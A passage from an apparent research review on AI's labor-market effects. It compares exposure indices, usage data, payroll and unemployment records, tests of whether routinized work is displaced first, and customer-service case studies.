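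The historical evidence about oversight is much weaker. The censuses and factory surveys counted supervisors and inspectors but did not record whether they had enough time to find mistakes or the authority to stop a machine. The errors were also different. A factory inspector could compare a rake with a good one, and a caller could hear that the switch had reached the wrong house, but a person checking AI may have to judge a persuasive written answer whose errors might stay hidden for months.

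## Comparisons of job content with AI exposure and AI use

Most research on AI compares occupations at one point in time, rather than studying a job before and after a machine arrived, as historians can. Researchers check whether the jobs that AI could do, or that people already use it for, are also repetitive or closely supervised. The results depend heavily on how they measure exposure and use.

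### Two ways to score exposure

Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 score O\*NET tasks. The raters had to imagine a language model that could read up to 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. On the scale described earlier, a task gets full credit if such a model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and half credit if that would require extra software.

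The half credit is a convention that strongly affects estimates of exposure. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, GPT-4 put 13.5 percent of tasks in the first group and 41.4 percent in the groups that require additional software or the ability to interpret images. The average score is therefore 0.135 + 0.207 = 0.342, with about 60 percent of it coming from tasks with half credit. If those tasks got no credit, 5.5 million American workers would be in occupations scoring above 0.5. The number is 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit, although all three counts assume the same AI abilities.

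Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published another common exposure score in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They linked the abilities each occupation requires to areas in which AI was making progress. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has, whatever its individual tasks are. Yu found that the two scores correlate at 0.83 across occupations, even though they have different starting points.

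### Measuring use from chat logs and from workers

Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned these records into the coverage scores introduced earlier. The score for each task is

r = U × F × a

U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related traffic, and F is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues scored the task at least 0.5. Otherwise, each is 0. The last term, a, runs from 0.5 when Claude only assists people to 1 when it does the task by itself.

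A task that GPT-4 rated 0 therefore gets no coverage, however often people use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only about 3 percent of Claude's usage, but excluding them guarantees some agreement between exposure and measured use. Among the remaining tasks, the exposure score barely predicts which ones people use Claude for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* compared pairs of tasks, one with recorded use and one without. The task with recorded use had the higher exposure score about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by chance.

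*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on four online surveys of about 5,000 American adults each, run between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation, picked the ones they did, and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. By the last survey, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task had a rate above 70 percent.

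Bick and colleagues compared each task's share of all AI use in their survey with its share in companies' chat logs. The correlation was only 0.34 for Claude's logs and about 0.1 for ChatGPT's and Microsoft Copilot's. The companies' logs also matched each other poorly.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to how companies classify conversations. The classifying software processes the text but usually has no record of the user's occupation, so it may label an economist's research as general data analysis. It put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages under editing documents, although O\*NET lists that activity only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Chat shares also depend on how many people do a task and how many chats it takes. If workers adopt AI at the same rate for two tasks, but one has twice as many workers and needs three times as many chats per worker, that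 task will have six times the share of conversations.

Workers answering surveys may not notice AI built into other software, and a report of regular AI use for a task doesn't show how much of the task the AI does.

### Clerical workers report less use than exposure predicts

The best exposure scores explained about half of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. Felten and colleagues' score explained 53 percent. Eloundou and colleagues' score explained 50 percent when tasks needing extra software got full credit, 40 percent when they got half credit, and under 5 percent when they got none.

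Bick and colleagues' predictions, which were based on exposure, overstated AI use in several clerical jobs. They predicted that 54 percent of receptionists would use AI, but only 8 percent did. Medical secretaries, bank tellers and data entry keyers also used it far less than predicted. Information security analysts and chief executives used it much more than predicted, at rates of 85 and 80 percent.

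Bick and colleagues suggest that people with autonomy can try AI whenever it seems useful, while standardized workflows and confidentiality rules hold clerical workers back. If so, routinization slows workers' own use of AI. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing adoption with a measure of autonomy. It also fits poorly with some unexpectedly high adoption rates, such as 49 percent among laundry and dry-cleaning workers. A few of these rates may be due to chance, because the analysis included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

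Another possibility matters more for displacement. An employer can have AI do clerical work without any clerk using it.

| Occupation | Workers who use AI on the job (survey) | Share of the job covered by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81% | 75% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 67% |

The columns measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast between the occupations is informative. Massenkoff and McCrory report that customer service tasks increasingly appear in traffic from software that companies connect directly to Claude. When a company's chatbot answers a customer, no agent has used AI, so a survey of agents won't count it. Programmers mostly operate the tools themselves, so they rank high on both measures. A low rate of use among clerical workers could therefore mean that AI hasn't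 reached their work or that AI does some of it without them.

Even good measures of job content would leave most differences in AI use between workers unexplained. In the survey, the task accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in whether people used AI for it. Adding a separate term for each person raised this to 44 percent. People who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, perhaps because they had already learned how.

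### Exposed occupations tend to allow more discretion

Yu compared 754 US occupations covering 92 percent of employment. The measure of restricted discretion averages O\*NET ratings of workers' freedom to make decisions and of how far they set their own tasks, priorities and goals. Yu reversed both five-point ratings so that a higher score meant less discretion. The repetition measure combines repetitive motions, repeated tasks and a pace set by equipment.

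Yu reports the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely occupations spread around the average. When exposure to language models was one standard deviation higher, restricted discretion was 0.334 standard deviations lower (95 percent interval −0.452 to −0.216). If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the middle occupation to one with more freedom than 63 percent of the others. Repetition was 0.102 standard deviations lower, but the interval ran from −0.233 to 0.028, so the data are compatible with a modest negative relationship or none. Both estimates compare occupations within the same broad group, such as management or construction.

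These estimates give every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it. When Yu weighted occupations by employment, the discretion estimate was stronger, at −0.458, and the interval for repetition still barely included zero.

Yu's results suggest the opposite of a simple deskilling forecast, in which AI should suit the jobs from which managers have removed the most decisions. The repetition estimate does not support the forecast either.

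Physical work may explain part of the result. When Yu adjusted the overall index of dull, dirty and dangerous conditions for physical demands, most of its association with exposure disappeared. Adding adjustments for wages and for the education, training and experience that jobs require made almost no difference. Yu made these adjustments only for the overall index, but the estimate for discretion could shrink too if jobs with little discretion tend to be more physical than others in the same group. Yu also did not test whether the estimates for discretion and repetition differ. Both were clearly negative with Felten and colleagues' score.

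A supplementary analysis gives more support to the deskilling forecast. Yu separated exposure to a language model alone from exposure that depends on extra software, and estimated how each was related to a combined score for repetition and restricted discretion. The coefficient for exposure to a model alone was 0.342 higher, with an interval from 0.216 to 0.467. So the work that a chatbot can speed up without further development is more routinized than the overall exposure score suggests, while the work that needs extra software is less like the deskilled jobs the forecast describes.

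### Routineness and AI capability in white-collar work

Gan reduced the problem of physical work by focusing on 400 white-collar occupations. Without seeing job titles, an AI model rated whether a leading language model with typical tools could do each task to a professional standard. Gan then averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double. These averages correlated at −0.07 with routine-task intensity. Squaring that correlation shows that routineness accounts for roughly half a percent of the variation in the AI ratings.

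That makes routineness a poor predictor of exposure among office jobs, but it does not mean that AI is weak at routine office work. A clerk's job can be routine and highly exposed, while a mathematician's is not routine but is also exposed, and pairs like this pull the correlation toward zero. Gan's white-collar group also includes healthcare practitioners such as oral surgeons, whose work is partly physical.

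Gan's separate score for execution and evaluation shows why routineness is a poor guide to what people contribute. Much of the work of proofreaders, accountants, underwriters and sports officials is judging, even though it is relatively routine. Floral designers, mathematicians, physicists and oral surgeons do less routine work, but much of it is producing or performing something. Execution and routineness correlate at 0.43 among white-collar occupations, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

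Occupations with more execution scored somewhat lower on AI capability (correlation −0.35). Underwriters, credit analysts and financial examiners scored high on AI capability, and their work involves a lot of evaluation. This matters for oversight because an underwriter's main job is to decide whether an application is acceptable. If an AI system replaced the underwriter, it would take over that judgment, and the insurer would need someone else to review it.

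To check the execution score, Gan had four people rate 200 randomly drawn task statements without seeing the AI's scores or each other's. On a scale from 0 to 100, two people rating the same task differed by about 24 points on average, and their ratings correlated at only 0.52. The AI's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four. Gan also left out each person in turn and compared how well that person's ratings and the AI's scores predicted the average of the other three. The AI's scores were the better predictor every time.

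This shows that the execution score is close to a consensus of human readers. It does not show that the consensus is right, because many tasks mix production and judgment and there is no outside standard for dividing them. The human coders also did not rate AI capability, the other variable in the −0.07 correlation. Gan instead compared the capability score with other measures, and found correlations of 0.80 with the Eloundou score and 0.48 with recorded Claude use in white-collar occupations.

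### Whether the new indices break with the old ones

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to score tasks by lasting features instead of current AI abilities. Three AI models rated about 19,000 tasks on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the work needs, and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage. The first two should make a task easier to automate, and the last two harder. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

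Schaal reports that the new index departs from forecasts made before language models. In a regression that included nine other measures, the index was negatively related to Frey and Osborne's forecast and to Felten and colleagues' score. It rose with routine cognitive work, such as clerical processing, and fell with routine manual work.

That regression is weaker evidence for a clean break than it appears, because each coefficient holds the other measures fixed, including the Eloundou score. Yu found that Felten and colleagues' score is very similar to the Eloundou score. When both are in one regression, the coefficient on each reflects only the small part that the other does not share, and its sign can be misleading. The contrast between routine cognitive and routine manual work is more useful, because it fits what language models can and can't do. Schaal's results on tacit knowledge are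 harder to use, because Schaal describes the relationship between tacit knowledge and wages as positive in some parts of the paper and negative in others.

*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, links 352 tests of AI performance to 14 cognitive abilities, then to 108 work tasks and 127 occupations. Its exposure index gives more weight to tests that attract more research, so it partly tracks what AI researchers work on. Exposure grew in every category of occupation between 2008 and 2024. High-skilled occupations were more exposed than elementary ones, such as those of cleaners and laborers.

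Accounting for risk can also change the ranking. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities on technical feasibility and the harm a mistake could cause. They capped the automation score at 0.3 for activities that risked serious litigation and at 0 for those that risked injury or death. Data scientists still scored about 0.70, which Gao and Huang treat as evidence against the theory that technology mainly replaces routine work. However, the low scores for dangerous work result from the caps. Employers may take more legal risk than the caps allow, especially if someone else bears the cost.

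### Clerical work and the problem of averages

Research for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, seems to support the opposite view. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, started from a representative sample of the 29,753 tasks in Poland's occupational classification and a survey of 1,640 workers. Clerical jobs were the most exposed, according to a summary by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade. The study's index also showed rising exposure in some highly digitized professional jobs.

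Both patterns can hold at once. Clerical jobs are routine and consist largely of reading, writing and entering data, which language models can do. Many other routine jobs, such as dishwashing and cleaning, are physical. An invented example with twenty occupations shows how this difference affects averages.

| Occupations | Text-based | Physical | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten routinized | Three, each scoring 0.8 | Seven, each scoring 0.1 | 0.31 |
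| Ten with wide discretion | Seven, each scoring 0.6 | Three, each scoring 0.1 | 0.45 |

In the table, routinized jobs have lower AI exposure on average, even though the routinized text-based jobs are the most exposed. A study of all twenty jobs would find higher AI exposure in jobs with more discretion, while a study of only the ten text-based jobs would find the reverse.

The invented numbers show how the ILO's finding and Yu's can both be true, but real office work doesn't match them neatly. In the example, exposure rises with routineness among text-based jobs, whereas Gan found almost no relationship across white-collar work as a whole. Routinized clerical jobs appear to share the top of the exposure ranking with analyst, programming and other jobs that allow much more discretion.

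Clerical work's place at the top also depends on the measure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* used seven AI models to re-rate O\*NET tasks, based on a 2026 description of what AI can do and evidence from news and research, then weighted the models to match recorded Claude use. Office and administrative support was among the groups that fell furthest below their Eloundou scores. Legal occupations rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new ranking is not neutral either, because matching the scores to Claude use pushed them toward the work Claude's customers do.

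These comparisons leave a narrower routinization claim. Among jobs that already consist of text and data, routinized work is highly exposed to AI, and an employer may find it easier to hand over in bulk. But the comparisons give little reason to expect AI to be able to do that work before less scripted office work.

### Limits of comparing scores with scores

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence because so many of them depend on O\*NET. The overlap noted earlier in Yu's study is common. Gan and Schaal had AI models rate O\*NET's task descriptions, Bick and colleagues used the database to choose which activities to show workers, and Anthropic uses it to classify conversations. If O\*NET describes a job badly, the error can appear on both sides of a comparison. This makes the ILO's use of Polish tasks especially valuable as a separate check.

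Many of the scores also rely on AI models judging what AI can do. Schaal treats a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou score as validation, but both methods had language models rate the same tasks, so both sets of ratings could contain the same errors about, say, what a court reporter does.

Ratings of individual tasks can also be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had AI models rate tasks without supporting evidence. Changing only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers altered the ratings of more than 20 percent of the tasks. When the models also received news reports, research abstracts and workplace details, the figure fell below 1.6 percent. More consistent ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but a score that changes with this setting is a poor basis for ranking similar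 jobs. Averaging many tasks should reduce this problem for whole occupations.

The most important information still missing is about earlier deskilling, and comparing old and new editions of O\*NET may not help much. Gan scored the 2021 and 2026 editions separately, and the occupations' execution scores correlated at 0.996. Either the balance between producing and judging barely changed in those five years, or the task descriptions were too general or updated too slowly to show the change. For example, a company could have rewritten its claims clerks' jobs around a script in 2022 without the change appearing in these data.

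## Employment records since 2022

Employment records show whether employers have begun replacing people with AI, while exposure scores show only where they could. Researchers now have more than three years of payrolls, unemployment claims and online résumés from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But most researchers have sorted jobs by AI exposure, and only a few by how routine the work is.

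### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most recent records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used them to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

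The employment records show no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. As a result, the two most exposed groups had 19 percent fewer young workers in June 2026 than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

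Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs do not explain the difference. Base pay hardly varied with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

The declines also vary with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automating use, in which Claude does a task by itself, from complementary use, in which it assists a person. In a regression that included both kinds and total use, each standard deviation of automating use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 percent among those aged 26 to 30, and 1 percent or less among those over 40. Complementary use had no clear association for the youngest workers and a small positive one for those over 40.

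This pattern fits displacement better than it fits a general slump in office hiring. The regression doesn't measure how routine each occupation was, so it doesn't show that routinization explains the pattern. The usage data also come from 2025 and later, after much of the change in employment had happened.

### Whether AI caused the gap

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. In AI-exposed groups such as computing and office support, that chance began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off.

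The timing matches interest rates better than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. The additional risk in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release looked large until Frank and colleagues allowed those occupations to respond differently to interest rates. It was then no longer significant and explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation.

These results are a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's release as the date when AI began to affect jobs. They are weaker evidence about the gap in the payroll records, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also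 underrepresented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the graduate job market was weak, in addition to any effect of AI.

Gan also found that exposed white-collar occupations were already growing more slowly in 2016–2019, before the pandemic. This pattern appeared in employer survey data even after adjusting for routineness and the share of execution tasks. The relationship between exposure and slower growth was steeper in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, but not significantly steeper than in 2016–2019.

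Payroll records show that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom accounts for 13 of those points and leaves 17 unexplained. The relative decline also continued after interest rates stabilized and began to fall, so it is hard to explain by rates alone.

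Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding controls. The estimates below compare employment growth among young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, at firms they could follow from 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job postings offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 |
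| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The interest-rate adjustment may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those changes mostly affected industries that produce goods.

Adjusting for the share of graduates makes the largest difference, cutting the gap roughly in half and leaving it only marginally significant. The larger estimate is better if that share mostly reflects how much of the work AI can do, since the adjustment then removes part of AI's effect, while the smaller one is better if it reflects separate problems for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as ends of a range. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs still lost young workers while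 the least exposed gained them, so a weak job market for graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

Remote work is a more disputed alternative explanation. Managers may find it harder to train beginners who work from home, and many jobs that people can do remotely are also exposed to AI. According to Gan, *The Broken Ladder* (2026), by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, included both remote work and AI exposure in the same hiring regressions. The association with AI exposure shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero, while the association with remote work remained.

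Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data and got the opposite result. Even after adjusting for remote work, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. The association with remote work disappeared. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings and defined juniors by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. Because similar methods gave such different results, remote work remains a plausible cause of part of the decline.

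The size of the gap is also uncertain because two data sources give different estimates. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, and the confidence interval included zero. In ADP's payroll data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but their estimates have opposite signs for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, which may explain part of the difference. Recent changes to the survey's population weights may also contribute.

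Comparing jobs within the same firm also weakens the result. The decline for young workers in the most exposed group is then about 7 percent. Under a stricter rule for which firms to include, it is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant.

### Employers that adopted AI

Comparing employers gives a more direct test. For *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms qualified, but they employed about 16 percent of the workers in the data.

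From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change. As in the payroll study, slower hiring explained most of the decline, and junior jobs with high AI exposure fell further than other junior jobs at the same firms.

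Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined the tasks listed in job postings. After 2023, adopters became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in junior postings, but made no similar change to senior ones. This is more direct evidence about tasks than an occupation's average exposure. They expected juniors to lose work because juniors do "routine yet cognitively demanding activities" such as debugging code and reviewing documents. But their tests sort tasks by AI exposure, so the results don't show whether the more routine tasks disappeared first.

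Adopters are larger than other firms and differ in other ways, which could affect hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates and found no evidence that it was. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's overall figures had already flattened relative to senior employment by mid-2022.

The decline began early, and firms rarely reorganize work within months of a new product, so managers may instead have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If so, the first cuts would follow managers' beliefs about which jobs AI could do, and some could reverse if those beliefs proved wrong. Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test this explanation directly.

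Gan compared the same occupations across industries instead of comparing firms. If AI adoption was reducing execution work, execution-heavy occupations should have shrunk most in sectors where more firms already used AI in 2017. They did in 2022–2025, but the estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though imprecise. Over 2019–2025 as a whole, there was no relationship. Sectors with more AI also used more specialized software, so Gan could not separate their effects.

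### Records from other countries

Studies from outside the United States have mixed results, and they also sort workers by AI exposure or use. According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of Danish research combined surveys with administrative records and found no measurable change in earnings, even though nearly everyone used chatbots at workplaces that supported them. That fits the very small Danish effects mentioned earlier. But the American payroll data show that hiring can fall while pay barely moves, so stable earnings do not rule out fewer openings for beginners.

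Gan describes two studies of the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin, whose data track hiring more directly. In one, occupations more exposed to language models made up a declining share of vacancies, and their employers asked for more education and experience. In the other, applicants to exposed occupations became less likely to get a positive response after ChatGPT's release, while the number of applications rose. The second result is weaker evidence of reduced demand than the first, because more applicants per vacancy would lower the response rate even if employers had as many jobs to fill.

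### Codified knowledge is not the same as routinized work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to testing routinization by asking whether AI replaces codified knowledge, which is formal, standardized and can be learned from courses, textbooks or written procedures. They contrast it with tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. They had an AI model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate each from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. They then averaged the ratings by occupation and classed each occupation as above or below average.

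Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that relied heavily on tacit knowledge. In a summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge "appears important", but in their full paper they call the estimates "purely suggestive".

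The codified score largely reflects schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as a proxy based on the formal education a job requires, along with the kinds of knowledge and activities involved. Their instructions for the AI rater, in the appendix, give subjects such as physics, law and medicine as examples of codified knowledge. Once they adjust for the share of college graduates, the codified result for young workers is no longer significant. The test therefore cannot show whether beginners fared worse because their knowledge was written down or because they were competing for graduate jobs. The tacit-knowledge result for experienced workers remains significant after the adjustment.

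Even a better measure of codified knowledge would not measure routinization. Written procedures and much of what universities teach both count toward the score, but only the procedures limit what a worker may do. A physicist learns from textbooks and then decides what to study and how, while a call-center agent may need little formal knowledge and still have to follow a script. That agent could receive a low codified score, because the rater's instructions classify customer service and handling complaints as tacit.

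### Direct tests of routineness

Two studies relate employment to routineness itself. Gan estimated the association between employment growth in 334 white-collar occupations and a standardized index of routine work, alone and together with execution and AI capability.

| Period | Routineness alone | Routineness alone, per year | Routineness, joint estimate | Execution, joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
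| 2019–2022 | −0.016 | −0.005 | Not significant | −0.27 |
| 2022–2024 | −0.031 | −0.016 | −0.022 | −0.25 |
| 2024–2025 | −0.006 | −0.006 | Not significant | −0.18 |

The routineness figures show the difference in growth for a one-standard-deviation increase in routineness, so −0.031 means about 3 percent lower growth over two years. The execution figures look much larger because they compare an imaginary occupation that is all execution with one that has none. The standard deviation of the execution share is only about 0.09, and an increase of that size went with about 2 percent lower growth in 2022–2024.

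The yearly routineness estimate roughly tripled just after ChatGPT's release, as one might expect if AI was displacing routine office workers first. But it then fell back to about its earlier level while AI use kept growing. As Gan warns, a significant result in one period and not in another doesn't show that the periods differ. The employment survey also pools three years of responses, which blurs changes between adjacent periods.

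Another of Gan's regressions comes closer to testing whether AI replaces people first in the more routinized part of the work it can do. Across 364 white-collar occupations from 2022 to 2025, growth was about 2.5 percent lower for each standard deviation of routineness, after adjusting for AI capability, recorded Claude use and execution. The regression did not test whether routineness mattered more where people used AI more. Ordinary software or falling demand for clerical services could therefore produce the same result in occupations where AI was barely used.

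Execution-heavy occupations were already growing more slowly before language models. Gan's yearly estimates were −0.088 for 2012–2016, −0.136 for 2016–2019, −0.103 for 2019–2022 and −0.136 for 2022–2025. In the six-year data for 2019–2025, comparing only occupations in the same broad family reduces the execution coefficient from about −0.70 to −0.14, which is no longer significant.

Gan also checked whether young people in execution-heavy occupations had become less likely to be employed than older people, and found no such effect. The check covers only people in the labor force who already have an occupation, so it would miss graduates who have not found a first job.

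Jeong, in *Cognitive-Level Heterogeneity in the Employment Effects of Routine Intensity and AI Exposure*, asked whether routine occupations departed from their earlier trends. Jeong had two AI models rate how routine each O\*NET task was and how mental or physical it was, then split occupations at the midpoint of the mental–physical scale. Jeong fitted a trend for each occupation to monthly US household survey data from 2003 to 2022, extended the trends to April 2026, and related departures from them to routineness and AI exposure.

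| | More routine occupations, relative to trend | More AI-exposed occupations, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly physical work | Lower employment | No significant difference |
| Mostly mental work | Higher employment | Lower employment |

For physical work, Jeong attributes the result to the older pattern in which machines and software replace routine tasks. The result for mental work, where AI is most useful, is harder to reconcile with the claim that routinization predicts replacement. Employment in occupations exposed to AI fell below trend, but employment in routine occupations was above trend. Routineness and exposure were uncorrelated among these occupations, so neither result simply follows from the other.

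An occupation can do better than its trend and still shrink. Suppose one had 100,000 workers in 2022 and was on course to have 70,000 by 2026. If it had 80,000 instead, Jeong's method would count that as a gain, although a fifth of the jobs had gone. This may reconcile Jeong's result with Gan's, since Gan compared growth rates without removing each occupation's trend. Routine office jobs could have kept shrinking faster than other office jobs but more slowly than their earlier trend, in which case AI has not sped up their decline.

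The result depends heavily on extending a curved trend for more than three years. An occupation that was shrinking quickly before 2022 may then shrink more slowly simply because few jobs remain to cut, and the method would again count this as a gain. The household survey covers only about 60,000 households a month, so its figures for many occupations are noisy. Jeong's raters gave the highest routineness scores to tasks that a machine could do without human discretion, so the scores partly measure how easy a task looks to automate.

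### How an older automation forecast fared

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) checks Frey and Osborne's computerization scores against employment changes from 2019 to 2024. These scores are a rough stand-in for routineness because they are high for jobs that seem to need little dexterity, creativity or social skill. The paper also compares them with a newer AI applicability score, based on how well Microsoft's Copilot handled an occupation's activities and how much of the work those activities covered. It includes only the 80 occupations with the highest and lowest applicability, and matches 70 of them to the older scores.

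The older forecast was better at identifying decline. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations with a high computerization risk and 6 percent in those with a moderate risk, and both groups did worse than low-risk occupations. Total employment in the occupations with the highest AI applicability grew by about 4 percent, despite falling slightly in 2024, while employment in those with the lowest applicability fell by about 1 percent.

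The high-risk average gives every occupation the same weight regardless of size, and a 131 percent rise in employment of fashion and other models distorts it. Without that occupation, the average decline would have been about 6 percent, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

Broady and colleagues list the change for each high-risk occupation, so those where AI is highly applicable can be separated from the rest. The averages below are calculated from that list.

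| High-risk occupations | Number | Average employment change |
|---|---|---|
| High AI applicability | 15 | −2% |
| High AI applicability, without models | 14 | −11% |
| Low AI applicability | 21 | −3% |

Excluding people who work as models, employment in the high-risk occupations fell most where AI could do much of the work. The largest losses were among telemarketers (51 percent) and switchboard operators (47 percent), while employment of proofreaders fell by 33 percent. Employment of technical writers and sales representatives grew despite high scores on both measures. This overall pattern is what one would expect if AI displaced people from routinized text and phone work before other work it could do.

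But fourteen occupations is a small sample, and three of them account for most of the average decline. The comparison also starts in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and includes the pandemic. Machines had already been replacing telephone operators for a century, so much of the loss in that kind of work was probably unrelated to language models.

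## Studies of workplaces and online labor markets

Studies of particular kinds of work can show how an employer decides what to hand over to AI and what happens afterward, which occupational averages can't. Some kinds of work also have one feature without another that usually accompanies it. Warehouse managers, for example, time workers to the second, but the work is physical.

### Customer service

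*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is now mostly of historical interest because it covers an early chat assistant. A software company gave the assistant to its support agents in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore. It raised problems solved per hour by about 15 percent across more than 5,000 agents, and the least experienced agents gained the most.

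If customers bring no more problems than before, a 15 percent gain means a company needs about 13 percent fewer agent hours (1 − 1/1.15). Most companies seem to have served more customers instead. Gartner, a research company that advises managers, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut agents because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers (Gartner, 2025).

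A year later the share had hardly changed. Gibson (2026), *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a new Gartner survey in which 21 percent of 275 leaders said their organizations had cut agents because of AI. Those organizations cut an average of 16.7 percent of their agents over 18 months. If all the organizations surveyed were the same size and the others cut nobody because of AI, about 3.5 percent of agents were cut overall.

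The true effect on jobs is probably larger. In the same survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and managers may not count an unfilled vacancy as a cut. In Gartner (2026), published in April, 63 percent were letting headcount shrink as people left, while 31 percent had made or planned layoffs through early 2027. In addition, 85 percent were giving agents new tasks. As with telephone operators, the people who remain may have more varied work than those who left.

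Several companies cut human agents and then took people back. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, head of the payments company Klarna, admitted in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered, according to Fortune (2025). This fits the earlier warning about metrics that miss the purpose of the work. eMarketer's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts after finding its AI systems "unable to cope".

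But these reversals were partial. Klarna brought in freelance agents but still did not replace employees who left. In the 2026 survey, 7 percent of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and another 11 percent planned to. Even if AI caused all the original cuts, about two thirds of the organizations that made them had not yet rehired anyone. CX Dive reports that Salesforce, a business software company, reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. The Washington Times (2026) lists Salesforce among companies that later added workers in redefined roles, but the companies did not disclose how many.

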